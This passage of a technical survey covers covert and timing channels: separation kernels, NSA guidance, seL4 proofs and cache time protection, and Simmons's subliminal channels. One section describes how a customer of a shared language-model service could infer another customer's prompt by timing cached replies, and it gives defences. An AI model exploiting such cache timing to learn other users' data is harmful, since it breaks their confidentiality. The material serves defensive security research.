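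The search covers only leaks between partitions. If an individual rule forbids the encryption program to send anything to a chart program in the same Secret partition, the analysis does not cover a covert channel between them. The directorate explains that a partition usually stands for a security level, and covert channel analysis is about leaks between levels. Levin and colleagues add that the covert channel requirements would be vacuous without the partition rules.

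### An analysis and an assumption

The profile lists covert channels among the threats that a conforming kernel must address. Its argument that the kernel does so has two premises:

1. NSA has checked the developer's analysis through its own testing and analysis, and the kernel satisfies the capacity limit.
2. If the kernel has covert channels, each program running on it has enough assurance, given the data it can access, to outweigh the risk that it will use them.

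The requirements conclude that the threat of an unauthorised flow through a covert channel is under control. The analysis alone does not support this, because the limit may be well above zero and even a slow channel can leak a key. The conclusion also depends on the assumption about the programs, which the kernel's evaluators do not test.

For example, the analysis might find one channel from Secret to Unclassified, with a capacity of 1 bit per second. The Secret partition on one ship might run a small navigation program that evaluators have examined thoroughly, while the same partition on another ship runs a large commercial mapping package that nobody has examined. A Trojan horse in that package could leak a 64-bit key in 64 seconds. Both ships have the same kernel with the same certificate, but the second premise is well supported only on the first ship.

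The Information Assurance Directorate states that the profile allows covert channels to exist and that any program could use them to violate the policy. If an installation cannot tolerate this risk, its programs need assurance at least in proportion to the value of the data. For the threats described in the profile, they need the same assurance as the kernel itself, which the directorate gives as "EAL6+". This is a very demanding standard, since the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels run from 1 to 7.

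Much of the appeal of a separation kernel is that engineers can concentrate on a few thousand lines of code and worry less about the programs that run on top. If every program with access to secrets has to meet the kernel's standard, much of that advantage disappears. The estimate of channel capacity still matters, because engineers can avoid this extra work where the remaining channels are slow enough to tolerate.

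The assumption is also less effective against side channels, because it ties the assurance a program needs to the data the program can access. A weather program in the Unclassified partition can access only unclassified data, so it may need very little assurance. But the cache could still leak information to it about a key that a fully trusted encryption program is using in another partition.

### A status report aboard a fighter plane

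The NSA's *Information Assurance Guidance for Systems Based on a Security Real-Time Operating System* (2005), written while the profile was still a draft, describes four scenarios for how such kernels fit into larger systems. The example for Scenario A is a system that a fighter plane might carry, with four processors joined by an Ethernet switch. Each processor runs its own separation kernel. A Secret sensor watches for threats such as missiles, an Unclassified partition releases countermeasures, and a Secret display program shows the user the situation.

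The display program on processor 2 also produces a basic status report for analysis after the mission. The report has to travel to an Unclassified memory module attached to processor 1, and someone later removes the module from the plane.

The display program first hands the report to a communications partition on its own processor. This partition has a list of which programs may send to which partitions on the other processors. The list allows the display program to send to a guard on processor 1, so the partition sends the report through the Ethernet switch, which makes no security decisions. A second communications partition, on processor 1, checks its own list and passes the report to the guard.

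The guard lets a message through only if it has the strict format of a status report and contains no classified information. It then passes the report to the Unclassified driver program that writes to the memory module.

The kernel on processor 1 does not by itself force the report to go through the guard. Its rules also let the communications partition send directly to the driver, because another processor stores Unclassified maintenance records on the same module. Only the communications partition's own list prevents the display program from using this direct route. NSA recommends that the communications partitions meet the same standard as the kernel and the guard, "medium robustness", because a failure in any of the three could expose Secret data. The display program needs only "basic robustness", roughly good commercial practice.

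The published rules for this example contain a mistake. On processor 2, the kernel's list lets the display program receive from the communications partition but not send to it. Because the kernel must block everything that is not on the list, the rules, read literally, would stop the status report at its first step. This error is harmless because it blocks a flow instead of opening one, but an error that opened a flow would also be easy to make. Under the profile, the kernel's evaluation does not cover such errors. The profile requires tools that correctly turn the written rules into configuration data, but the system's designers must decide whether the rules make sense.

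Even with correct rules and a strict format, a report can carry a hidden message. If the report has ten fields with four acceptable values each, and the guard cannot check which values are true, a Trojan horse in the display program could use the fields to send 20 bits per report. The kernel's covert channel analysis would not include these bits, because the policy permits the flow.

NSA does not recommend a covert channel analysis of the whole system in Scenario A, because every user is a US citizen cleared for all the data on board. If Secret information leaks into an Unclassified partition, the people who use that partition are allowed to know it. Individual components may still need an analysis. NSA's example is an encryption module, which evaluators might examine for leaks of its critical security parameters.

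This reasoning is sound for the people on the plane, but the memory module leaves the plane as an Unclassified object. On processor 3, the Secret sensor program runs alongside an Unclassified driver. If the sensor program signals to the driver through their shared processor, the driver can pass the information to the programs that control the countermeasures and keep the maintenance log, which ends up on the module. Every step after the first is a permitted flow between Unclassified partitions. NSA may be right to consider the attack unlikely, since it needs several malicious programs and someone on the ground to read the log, but the users' clearances do not rule it out.

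### How the advice changes with the risk

NSA's other scenarios involve more sensitive data, less trusted users or wider connections.

| Scenario | Example | Most sensitive data | Users | Outside connections | Advice on covert channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fighter plane | Secret | US, all cleared for Secret | Limited | No analysis of the whole system |
| B | Fighter plane | Top Secret | US and allied, some uncleared | Limited | Systematic analysis, with particular attention to cryptography |
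| C | Ground vehicle | Secret | US and foreign, some uncleared | Secret and unclassified military networks, the latter joined to the Internet | Systematic analysis |
| D | Ground vehicle | Top Secret, including specially restricted intelligence | US and foreign, some uncleared | As in C, plus a Top Secret network | Redesign the system |

In Scenario B, the NSA recommends the analysis because some users are not allowed to see all of the data. In its example, the removable memory module also holds Top Secret data, so people would handle the whole module as Top Secret. This handling closes the route by which data could leave the plane in Scenario A.

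Scenario C adds the outside networks, which NSA warns could introduce further covert channels. NSA recommends a high-robustness kernel in both scenarios, but accepts that some channels will remain because real-time programs have deadlines and need to share resources efficiently. The officials who approve the system for use must decide how much of this risk to accept.

The example for Scenario C shows how much can depend on that decision. One of its processors runs both the Secret display program and an Unclassified web browser that reaches the Internet through the unclassified military network. NSA recommends only basic robustness for both programs, reasoning that they could damage the system's integrity or availability but not its confidentiality.

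That is true only if the kernel leaves no useful channel between them. Otherwise a Trojan horse in the display program could signal to the browser, and the browser could send the secret to anyone. Under the 2007 profile's assumption, the display program would need the same assurance as the kernel unless the system's owners could tolerate the remaining leakage. The two documents are therefore consistent only if the covert channel analysis finds very little leakage.

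NSA advises against building a system like Scenario D. Anyone on the Internet could try to subvert its unclassified programs, which would share a processor with some of the country's most sensitive intelligence. In several places, only a single component would separate the two. NSA advises against relying that heavily on even a high-robustness component, given the limits on how well anyone can analyse a complex system. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* had rejected any mixing of security levels on one processor, whereas NSA rejects it only in this extreme case.

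Some of NSA's advice applies to every scenario. NSA identifies the processor's cache as a possible covert channel and suggests that the kernel could flush it whenever it switches partitions, although this could slow the system significantly. If the cache was off during the kernel's evaluation, it should stay off unless someone analyses the effect of turning it on. Devices that read and write memory directly, which Rushby's designers had banned, are acceptable if they pass an evaluation at the same level as the kernel.

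The advice on changing hardware is less cautious. If a customer moves an evaluated kernel to a different processor without altering the code, NSA suggests considering penetration tests but does not think a full re-evaluation is necessary. Yet the capacity of a timing channel depends as much on the processor's caches and buses as on the code. A kernel that leaks 1 bit per second on one board might leak far more on another, and a penetration test aimed at taking control of the kernel could easily miss the faster leak. The 2007 profile is stricter in principle because it includes the hardware in the product under evaluation.

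### INTEGRITY-178B and the withdrawal of the profile

INTEGRITY-178B, an aircraft operating system from the American company Green Hills Software, passed an evaluation against the profile in 2008, with a certificate at level EAL6+. The profile required NSA's own staff to try to break into the kernel and to check the covert channel analysis.

The certificate applied to one version of the kernel on a particular board with a PowerPC processor. It is good evidence about that combination, but it does not show whether a given customer's programs satisfied the profile's second premise. No other government had to accept the certificate, because countries that use the Common Criteria had agreed to recognise each other's certificates only up to level 4.

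NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 and stopped certifying separation kernels against it. In its explanation, the agency repeated a warning from the 2007 text that conformance to the profile, "by itself, does not offer sufficient confidence" that a larger system containing the kernel protects national security information. The argument about covert channels has the same weakness, because certifying the kernel leaves the programs, the guards and the configuration unexamined.

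Vendors have since disputed how relevant the profile still is. Green Hills continues to cite its certificate as evidence of unusually high assurance. The evaluation deserves some weight, because NSA tested the covert channel analysis and most products never undergo such testing. But the evidence concerns hardware from 2008 and does not extend to newer processors. The profile's withdrawal did not change what the evaluation had established about the older hardware. A vendor's claim that it designed a kernel to meet the profile is much weaker evidence than an evaluation.

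Two research projects funded by the European Union, both now finished, continued this work in Europe. EURO-MILS drafted a Common Criteria profile for operating systems based on separation kernels, and its successor, certMILS, wrote a base profile to which developers can add modules for particular functions. These profiles remain useful as templates, but they came from research groups and lack the official backing that the NSA gave the American profile.

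### Accidental delay and deliberate signals

The "178B" in the Green Hills product's name refers to DO-178B, a standard for developing aviation software. NSA warns that meeting this standard does not count as a security evaluation. Aviation engineers still study many of the same leaks between partitions because they worry that one program might delay another.

ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems, lets several applications share a computer in separate partitions. Each partition has its own memory and a fixed window of processor time in a repeating schedule. Partitions exchange messages only through ports that the system's designers configured. The fixed windows also improve security, because if a Secret program finishes early and the processor stays idle until the window ends, the next partition cannot tell how much work the Secret program did by measuring when its own turn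 begins.

This works less well on a processor with several cores, which run programs at the same time. Two programs on different cores can compete for a cache or memory access even if each keeps to its own schedule. NSA's 2005 guidance excluded such processors. The 2007 profile allowed kernels to run on several processors at once, but warned that covert channel analysis would probably be harder.

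In AMC 20-193, published in 2022, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers using multicore processors to identify "interference channels", through which software on one core can affect software on another via shared hardware. Developers must also verify that their remedies work. If they have not shown that a program is protected from interference, they must confirm its longest running time by testing it with all the software running in its final configuration.

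An interference channel can use the same hardware as a covert channel. On the VAX, a Secret program signalled by flooding the memory bus with requests. In an aircraft, a navigation program that uses memory heavily might slow a flight-control program through the same kind of bus. The safety engineer wants to know whether the flight-control program could miss a deadline, which can happen even if no program is trying to send a signal.

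A security analyst can use the list of interference channels from this kind of work to decide where to look for covert channels. If tests show that one core can greatly slow another, a sender could probably use the slowdown as a signal.

The reverse inference is much weaker, because a delay that is harmless for safety may still be enough to carry a secret. Suppose that one core can slow a short operation on another by at most 1 microsecond, while random variation in the timing is typically about 10 microseconds. A safety engineer could ignore the effect. But a receiver that times the operation 1,000 times a second can average 2,500 timings for each bit. If the random variations are independent of each other, the typical error in the average falls to

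10 / √2,500 = 0.2 microseconds.

The receiver can now distinguish a 0 from a 1, which differ by 1 microsecond, with an error rate below 1%. Each bit takes 2.5 seconds, so the channel carries about 0.4 bits per second and leaks a 64-bit key in 160 seconds.

Tests with the intended software are also limited because they measure interference only when the programs behave as their designers expect. A Trojan horse can use memory in a pattern that no legitimate program would produce, and repeat that pattern whenever it has something to send. Engineers often run special programs that load the shared hardware as heavily as possible, which comes closer to the behavior of a hostile sender. But engineers use these programs to find the longest delay, whereas a sender needs two delays that the receiver can reliably tell apart, and both may be short.

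How far the safety evidence also applies to covert channels depends on the remedy. If the designers give each core its own portion of the cache, so that neither can push out the other's data, they remove that source of delay and that way of signalling. If they only show that the delay stays within a limit, a sender can still signal by varying the delay below that limit, and someone has to estimate the channel's capacity separately.

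## How seL4 was proved free of storage channels, and the work on timing channels

The 2007 profile requires a search for covert channels, but a search can miss some. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of channels, including those nobody has thought of, provided that its model of the system includes whatever carries them.

In 2013 Murray, Matichuk and colleagues in Sydney completed such a proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system core that supplies a few basic services and leaves everything else to ordinary programs. Their paper, *seL4*, proves that a suitably configured seL4 has no covert storage channels between partitions through any part of the machine that the kernel handles. The proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C. INTEGRITY-178B already had a machine-checked proof about information flow, but it covered a hand-written model that only careful informal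 argument connected to the code.

The seL4 proof assumes that once the system has started, all programs are malicious and work together, whereas the 2007 profile relied on trustworthy programs. The proof does not cover timing channels, which several of the same researchers have worked on since.

### Noninterference on a fixed schedule

Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition of noninterference, one program's output must stay the same when another program's inputs are deleted from the history. This doesn't suit a kernel that gives its partitions turns on a fixed timetable. The timetable may be available to every partition and shows how many turns the others have had, which the definition would count as a leak. Murray and colleagues instead proved a property called nonleakage, which allows a partition to find out that another has had its turn, but not what the other's memory contains.

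To state this exactly, say that two states of the machine, s and t, match for a partition p if everything p can read, directly or through the kernel's replies, is the same in both. Let sources(n, s, p) be the set of partitions that the policy allows to influence p during the next n steps from s. Nonleakage requires the following for every p, every n, and all states s and t that the machine can reach:

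If s and t match for the scheduler and for every partition in sources(n, s, p), then the states n steps later also match for p.

Suppose someone changes only the sailing orders in the Secret partition of the ship's computer. An Unclassified program with no permitted flow from Secret must see exactly what it would have seen without the change, no matter how many steps it waits.

The set of sources depends on which programs run and in what order. Suppose Secret may send to a guard and the guard may send to a radio program, but Secret may not send to the radio program directly. If Secret runs and then the guard runs, Secret is one of the radio program's sources, because the guard can pass on what it has just received. If the guard runs first, Secret is not a source over those two steps, because the guard doesn't run again to pass on what Secret writes.

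An unwinding proof establishes nonleakage, like Goguen and Meseguer's property, through a condition on a single step. Write r for the partition that is running. For every p and all reachable states s and t:

If s and t match for p and for the scheduler, and also match for r whenever r may send to p, then they still match for p after one step.

This condition is equivalent to nonleakage. To see why it implies nonleakage, take two states that match for the scheduler and for all of p's sources over n steps. The scheduler's state is the same in both, so the same partition r runs. Any partition q that can still influence p in the remaining n − 1 steps was already a source, so the states match for q. If r may send to q, then r was also a source, because it could reach p through q, so the states match for r too. By the one-step condition, the states still match for q after the step. This holds for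 every such q, and the states still match for the scheduler because no partition can influence it, so the same assumptions hold for the next step. Repeating the argument n times shows that the final states match for p.

### How the proof applies to seL4

A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a block of memory, only if it holds a capability, which is an unforgeable token that combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. Sewell and colleagues proved in 2011 that a program can change only what its capabilities authorise it to change, and that in suitable configurations no program can increase its authority.

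That result covers the case in which r is not allowed to send to p. r cannot change anything p reads, so two states that matched for p before r's step still match after it.

Most of the work went into the case where r may send to p, particularly where a request crosses a partition boundary. seL4 has a one-way notification whose sender never waits for an answer. To deliver one, the kernel must check whether a program in the other partition is waiting for it. If the sender could detect any difference, the receiver could pass information back by choosing whether to wait. The team considered every state the receiving end might be in and proved that the sender sees the same result in all of them.

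Murray and colleagues did this work on a specification of the kernel written for Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks each step of a proof. An earlier proof, which took about 25 person-years, had established that the C code does only what the specification allows. This is not quite enough for secrecy. If a specification allows a random-number function to return any integer, code that returns a secret integer satisfies it, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out.

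The team therefore had to remove from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. In several places, the kernel had been making such choices based on data that the specification left out, and each of these places was a potential storage channel. This work took about 23 person-months, compared with 26 for the information-flow proof.

During the proof, the team found no leak that required a repair to the code, although they had to add the fixed timetable. They also found features that partitions must not use across a boundary. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last token for it disappears, so a partition that gives up its own token might be able to tell whether another partition still has one. Nobody had explicitly considered this channel before. The remedy is to store a spare copy of every boundary-crossing token at start-up in a container that no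 partition can open, so that no partition ever holds the last copy.

The theorem applies only if the start-up program hands out tokens that match the policy and disables all interrupts (signals that devices send to get the processor to respond) except the timer's. Programs therefore have to keep checking their devices for data. Devices also may not read or write memory directly, and the machine must have a single processor. These restrictions are common among separation kernels.

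The team also assumed that the compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the hardware work correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a further proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C program, which removes the need to trust the compiler.

The proof still relies on an assumption about the hardware, which could hide an ordinary storage channel. Suppose engineers move seL4 to a processor with extra registers and forget to clear them when switching partitions. One partition could leave a message there for the next. If the kernel never reads those registers, they are not in the model, and the proof would still succeed.

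### A model without time

The 2013 model represents time only as a count of timer ticks. It treats everything a partition does between one tick and the next as a single step, and it includes no cache and no record of how long an operation takes.

An Unclassified program can read the same values from memory in two runs, but more slowly in one because the Secret partition has pushed the program's data out of the cache. The model cannot represent this difference in timing, so both runs go through identical states. Nonleakage compares states, so it holds whether or not the real machine leaks in this way.

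Murray and colleagues list timing channels that certainly exist in seL4, including one through the cache and one through the schedule that gives partitions turns on the processor. The kernel ignores interrupts while it handles a request, so a partition can keep the processor slightly longer by making a request just before its turn ends. The next partition can notice that its turn began late. The kernel could prevent this by refusing requests near the end of a turn, if engineers know the longest time any request can take. The team left that decision to whoever deploys the system, because refusing these requests reduces performance.

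### How a cache carries a message between turns

Each core of an Intel Haswell processor has a 32 KiB first-level data cache. The cache consists of 64 sets that hold eight blocks of data each, and the data at any given memory address can go into only one set.

Suppose that Secret and Unclassified take turns on one core. During its turn, the Unclassified program reads enough of its own data to fill the cache. A Trojan horse in the Secret partition then reads data that belong in 20 of the cache's sets, which pushes the Unclassified data out of those sets. On its next turn, the Unclassified program times itself reading its data again. The data for those 20 sets now come from a slower level of memory, so the program can estimate from the total time how many sets the Trojan horse used. If it could distinguish 64 different totals, each turn would carry log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

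Other parts of the core can carry messages in the same way. For instance, the core stores recent translations of memory addresses, and it records which way a program's branches went so that it can predict the next one. Both records make a program run faster or slower depending on what ran before it.

The technique also works as a side channel. In *Time Protection*, Ge and colleagues reproduced an attack on the encryption program GnuPG in which a spy program ran on a different core and shared only the largest cache with GnuPG. The spy program detected activity in one cache set each time GnuPG squared a number. A long gap between squarings meant the next bit of the secret key was 1, and a short gap meant it was 0.

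### Time protection, measure by measure

Fuzzy time, on the VAX, made the receiver's clocks inaccurate. In an experimental version of seL4, Ge and colleagues instead kept the clocks accurate and tried to remove the timing differences that programs could measure. They combined several defences, partly because some would open new channels if used alone.

On each switch between partitions, the kernel flushes the caches and predictors inside the core, so that they are in the same state whenever the next partition starts. Arm processors have instructions for this. Intel's Haswell had none that emptied only the first-level caches, so the kernel displaced their contents by reading through one buffer and executing jumps through another.

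Flushing the larger caches takes too long, and it doesn't help if another core is using the same cache at that moment. The kernel divides these caches by page colour. It hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KiB, and a page's physical address determines which part of a large cache can hold it. Pages that compete for the same part have the same colour. With a cache of size S, w blocks per set and pages of size P, the number of colours is

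S / (w × P).

Haswell's second-level cache holds 256 KiB with eight blocks per set, and pages are 4 KiB, which gives 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours. If Secret's pages use only four colours and Unclassified's use only the other four, neither can push the other's data out of this cache. The same formula gives the first-level data cache a single colour, so the kernel cannot divide it and has to flush it.

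Even with coloured memory, both partitions still call the same kernel, whose code takes up space in the cache. To test whether this leaks information, Ge and colleagues had a sender make one of three kernel requests, or none, while a receiver monitored the parts of the cache that the kernel uses. The channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second. Their remedy gives each partition its own copy of the kernel's code, its stack and nearly all its data, stored in memory with that partition's colours.

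Flushing creates a channel of its own, because the data cache takes longer to empty the more modified data it holds, which the hardware has to write back to memory first. A Trojan horse could signal by modifying more or less data before the end of its turn. The kernel therefore pads each switch to a fixed length, 58.8 microseconds on Haswell and 62.5 on the Arm processor in the tests. The padding works only if no switch can take longer than that.

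Finally, a Secret program could set a device to interrupt the processor during the Unclassified partition's turn. The kernel prevents this by blocking every interrupt that belongs to another partition.

### The 2018 measurements

Ge and colleagues tested the design on a Haswell processor and an Arm Cortex A9. They estimated mutual information, which here is the average number of bits the receiver learns from each signal if the sender uses all signals equally often. Noise can make this estimate positive even if there is no channel, so they shuffled the receiver's results 100 times to destroy any real connection with the signals. From these shuffled results, they calculated the highest estimate that chance would plausibly produce. They treated an estimate above this limit as evidence of a leak, unless it was under a thousandth of a bit.

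The table gives the results in thousandths of a bit per signal, with the chance limit in brackets.

| What carries the signal | Haswell, unprotected | Haswell, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Stored address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
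| Stored branch targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The second-level cache on Haswell still leaked 50.5 thousandths of a bit after protection. If two partitions alternate in turns of 10 milliseconds, that comes to about 2.5 bits per second, enough to leak a 64-bit key in about 25 seconds. Ge and colleagues attribute the leak to the prefetcher, which loads data that it predicts a program will need. With the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit, still above the limit of 4.1 that chance could explain.

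The cut-off of a thousandth of a bit is also lenient when signals are frequent. With separate kernel copies, the channel through the kernel's code on Haswell fell from 0.79 bits per signal to 0.0006, which Ge and colleagues call closed or negligible. But that is still above the chance limit of 0.0001, and the sender signalled 500 times a second. If the remaining leak is real, it amounts to 0.3 bits per second, which is above the Orange Book's threshold for auditing and would leak a 64-bit key in under four minutes.

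On the Arm processor, no estimate in the table exceeds its chance limit, but some of the limits are high. For stored branch targets, chance alone could produce an estimate of 73.5 thousandths of a bit, so the test could have missed a leak as large as the one in Haswell's second-level cache. These results show that time protection removes most of each large channel, but they are much weaker evidence that nothing remains.

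The protection added little overhead. A switch took about 30 microseconds on either processor before padding, compared with 271 on Haswell and 414 on the Arm chip if the kernel emptied every cache. Most standard test programs slowed down by less than 2 per cent on Haswell and less than 1 per cent on Arm when confined to half of the cache. When an attacking program shared the core, the full set of measures slowed the selected test programs by at most 5.5 per cent. One test program ran faster with protection because the attacker could no longer push that program's data out of the cache.

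None of this closes the memory-bus channel, which fuzzy time was designed to counter. Ge and colleagues assumed that only one partition runs at any moment, even on a machine with several cores. If the cores run different partitions at once, a Trojan horse can still signal over the bus, and they thought this was probably impossible to prevent on the hardware of the day. They expected side channels over the bus to be infeasible, so dividing the caches still helps a cloud customer whose software contains no Trojan horse.

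### What the processor has to provide

A kernel can flush only the state that the processor provides a way to flush. Ge, Yarom and Heiser (2018), in *No Security Without Time Protection*, tried every documented reset on three Intel processors released between 2011 and 2015 and an Arm processor from 2015. No reset closed the branch-history channel on any of the four.

Intel had meanwhile released an update in response to Spectre, an attack that makes a processor run fragments of a victim's code as the sender in a covert channel. The first version, which Intel withdrew, closed most of the remaining channels on the two newer Intel chips, and a later version closed them all. But the kernel still had to empty every cache on each switch, and on the oldest Intel chip this could take 12 milliseconds, longer than a 10-millisecond turn.

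They concluded that the instruction-set architecture, the published description of what a processor's instructions do, is not a sufficient basis for security. It deliberately leaves out caches and predictors so that manufacturers can change them. They proposed extending the description to guarantee that the operating system can either divide or reset any shared hardware state that affects timing. State that several programs use at the same moment has to be divided. This rules out hyperthreading between partitions, since two threads running at once on one core share nearly everything in it. Ge (2019) likewise writes in *Principled Elimination of Microarchitectural Timing Channels through Operating-System Enforced Time Protection* that the whole approach works if manufacturers provide ways to clear all the shared state.

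Wistoff and colleagues later built such a mechanism into an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction, fence.t, clears all the state in the core that the instruction-set architecture does not specify, then waits until a set minimum time has passed. According to Buckley and colleagues, it closed every known channel of this kind on that processor. Adding it enlarged the circuitry by 0.4 per cent, and running it took no longer than flushing the data cache. Such support therefore seems to require little extra circuitry or time, at least on a processor whose designers can inspect and change every part. A buyer of an Intel or Arm chip still depends on the manufacturer to add something similar.

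### Turning questions about time into questions about storage

Proving anything about timing looks hopeless at first, because manufacturers do not publish enough detail for anyone to calculate how long an instruction will take. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that a proof does not need to know. Suppose that the time an instruction takes is

time = f(h),

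where h is the hardware state that affects it and f is some fixed function. If h is the same in two runs, then f(h) is the same too, whatever f is. It is therefore enough to prove that the Secret partition cannot alter the h on which an Unclassified instruction depends. That is a claim about stored state, and the seL4 team already knew how to prove such claims.

Heiser and colleagues went through what an Unclassified program can do and found that Secret cannot influence how long any of it takes. The time for an ordinary instruction depends on the cached copies of its code and data, which are either in parts of the cache that Secret cannot reach or in parts that the kernel flushed at the last switch. The time for a kernel request depends on the partition's own copy of the kernel and on a little shared data, which each switch must leave in a fixed condition. The switch itself is padded to a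 fixed length.

The argument fails if something outside h affects the time, such as an undocumented predictor that the kernel cannot reset. The 2018 tests had just found state of that sort in every processor they covered.

Buckley and colleagues set out to turn the sketch into a machine-checked proof. The contents of a cache depend on the order in which the kernel reads and writes memory, but seL4's specification does not record that order, and compilers and processors can change it. Buckley and colleagues therefore track a set of addresses that the kernel might touch during a step, rather than an exact sequence, and include an address when in doubt. If the set is {1, 2}, the proof must hold for every possible sequence of reads, writes and flushes that involves only addresses 1 and 2. The extra addresses do no harm as long as they belong to the running partition.

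They proved in Isabelle/HOL that no secret from another partition reaches any hardware state that the running partition can observe, including the clock, if the kernel meets three conditions. It must satisfy the one-step condition for storage, with the set of touched addresses counted as part of the state. Each step must touch only the running partition's share of memory, and the kernel must carry out its switches correctly. The theorem also relies on hardware requirements, such as a flush that clears everything in the core.

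This result applies to any kernel that meets the conditions, but in 2023 the team had not yet proved that seL4 meets them. They had added the touched addresses to seL4's specification and were repairing the existing proofs, which ran to well over a million lines. They had not made significant progress on extending the result to the C code. The seL4 code was therefore proved free of storage channels, but the evidence that it was free of timing channels consisted of the conditional theorem and measurements.

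The attempt was still useful because it exposed a mistake in the earlier design. Ge and colleagues had the kernel read its small amount of shared data into the cache at each switch, so that the data would always be in the same condition afterwards. Buckley and colleagues realised that this does not work, because no series of ordinary reads is certain to leave a cache in a known state unless an engineer knows exactly how the cache chooses what to discard. A test on one processor could easily miss the problem. Their version reduces the shared data to little more than the timetable, which the kernel always reads in the same order.

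They repeated the test of the kernel-code channel on the RISC-V processor with fence.t. With a shared kernel, the measured leak was 9.6 thousandths of a bit per signal. With separate copies of the kernel, it was 0.1 thousandths, equal to the chance limit.

The 2023 theorem covers a single core and partitions with no permitted flows between them, so it would not apply to the ship's computer, where weather reports go from Unclassified to Secret. When a program sends a notification, the kernel writes to the receiver's memory, and the time this takes depends on what the receiver has in the cache. An Unclassified program could therefore learn something about Secret by timing how long it takes to notify it. The 2013 proof had ruled out the storage version of this leak. The timing version is harder to stop, because the write also leaves traces in the core's own caches, which padding the request's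 duration does not remove. Buckley and colleagues left it for future work.

### Timing between customers of a language-model service

The same kind of leak can arise when one company runs a language model for many customers. The model must process a whole prompt before it starts to answer. The server can store the intermediate results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same text, which makes the answer start sooner.

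If the server reuses one customer's results for another, a customer can guess the opening of someone else's prompt, send it, and time the reply. If the reply starts unusually quickly, someone has probably sent the same text recently. The guesser learns this without reading any of the other customer's data, and the server's access checks all work. As with seL4 in 2013, the isolation covers what each side can read but not how long an operation takes.

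The amount of information leaked depends on how well the attacker can guess. If the victim's prompt begins with one of ten equally likely standard forms, identifying the form reveals log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A random 64-bit key would be safe unless the attacker could confirm it one short piece at a time.

Two remedies from time protection also apply here. The operator can keep each customer's stored results separate, which corresponds to dividing a cache by colour, but the server must then repeat work when different customers send the same text. The operator can instead delay each reply that uses stored results, so that it takes as long as it would have without them. Customers then lose the faster replies, but the operator still saves the computation.

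## Messages hidden in inspected text, from Simmons's treaty problem to the limits of detection

Even a kernel with no covert channels would deliver the ship's supply request, along with any signal the Trojan horse had hidden in its wording. Cryptographers began studying leaks inside permitted flows in the late 1970s because of an arms-control proposal under which the United States would have inspected every message on its way to Moscow.

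### One bit from each silo

In 1978 the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union count its Minuteman missiles without learning where they were. Gustavus Simmons, who led work on cryptography at Sandia National Laboratories, recounts this in *The history of subliminal channels* (1998). According to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*, giant trucks would have moved 100 missiles at random around a field of 1,000 silos. Observers could not have told whether a truck was loaded, so a Soviet first strike would have had to destroy every silo.

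Each silo would have held a Soviet sensor that sent a single bit through an American monitoring station to report whether a missile was there. If the sensors reported missiles in more than 100 silos, the United States would have broken the agreement.

The Soviets needed to know that the Americans had not forged the reports, so the sensor would have added a digital signature, a number computed from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot produce one. The Americans needed to know that a report contained only the permitted bit.

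Ten extra bits would have been enough to identify a silo, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Even two would have shown which quarter of the field a report came from. Because the sensors stayed in place while the missiles moved, five reports with two hidden bits each would have located a sensor permanently, if it could determine its own position and Moscow could tell which reports came from it. Every later report would then have shown whether a known silo was full.

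Simmons realised that the authentication data could carry hidden bits. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), he explains the simplest case, in which every permitted message has two valid encrypted forms. A receiver who can tell the two forms apart learns one extra bit from which one was sent. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The monitor can't learn the hidden bit by reading the decrypted message, because both forms decrypt to the same message.

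In this version, the hidden bits weaken the protection against forgery. Suppose a 48-bit message comes with 16 more bits for authentication. A forger who picks a 64-bit string at random has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hitting a valid one. If every message has 1,024 valid forms, so that the choice among them can carry ten hidden bits, the forger's chance rises to 1 in 64. To get the locations, Moscow would have had to accept reports that were easier to forge.

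Newer signature schemes removed this trade-off. Simmons examined two in which a signed message is about three times as long as the message alone. The message accounts for one third of the bits and authentication for another. The remaining third does neither, because each message has an enormous number of valid signatures, so a sender can hide as much information as it sends openly. J. M. Pollard broke one of the schemes within a week of Simmons's talk, but the hiding method worked equally well in the other. By 1998, Simmons thought that the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

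The receiver in these two schemes needs the signer's secret key to read the hidden message, and anyone with that key can forge signatures. Two parties who distrust each other might not accept this, but it would have been no obstacle for the Soviet Union, because it was to build the cryptographic part of the sensor.

The remedy in *Nuclear Command and Control* is a signature scheme with no random choice, so that each message has exactly one valid signature. The sensor could then send only two different reports, one for each answer, and could vary only whether and when it sent them. In the chapter's civilian example, an office that issues digital passports could hide a holder's HIV status or criminal record in the signature, unless the scheme allows only one.

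The United States never adopted the missile plan. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to the plan's cost, and the NSA thought his attack would work in theory but be easy to prevent in practice. All accounts of the episode seem to come from Simmons, who published the details about twenty years later with illustrations based on notes he no longer understood. One ScienceBlogs reader doubted that SALT II, the treaty in the story, required any reduction in Minuteman missiles. These doubts about the history do not affect the mathematics, which Simmons published in full.

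### The prisoners' problem

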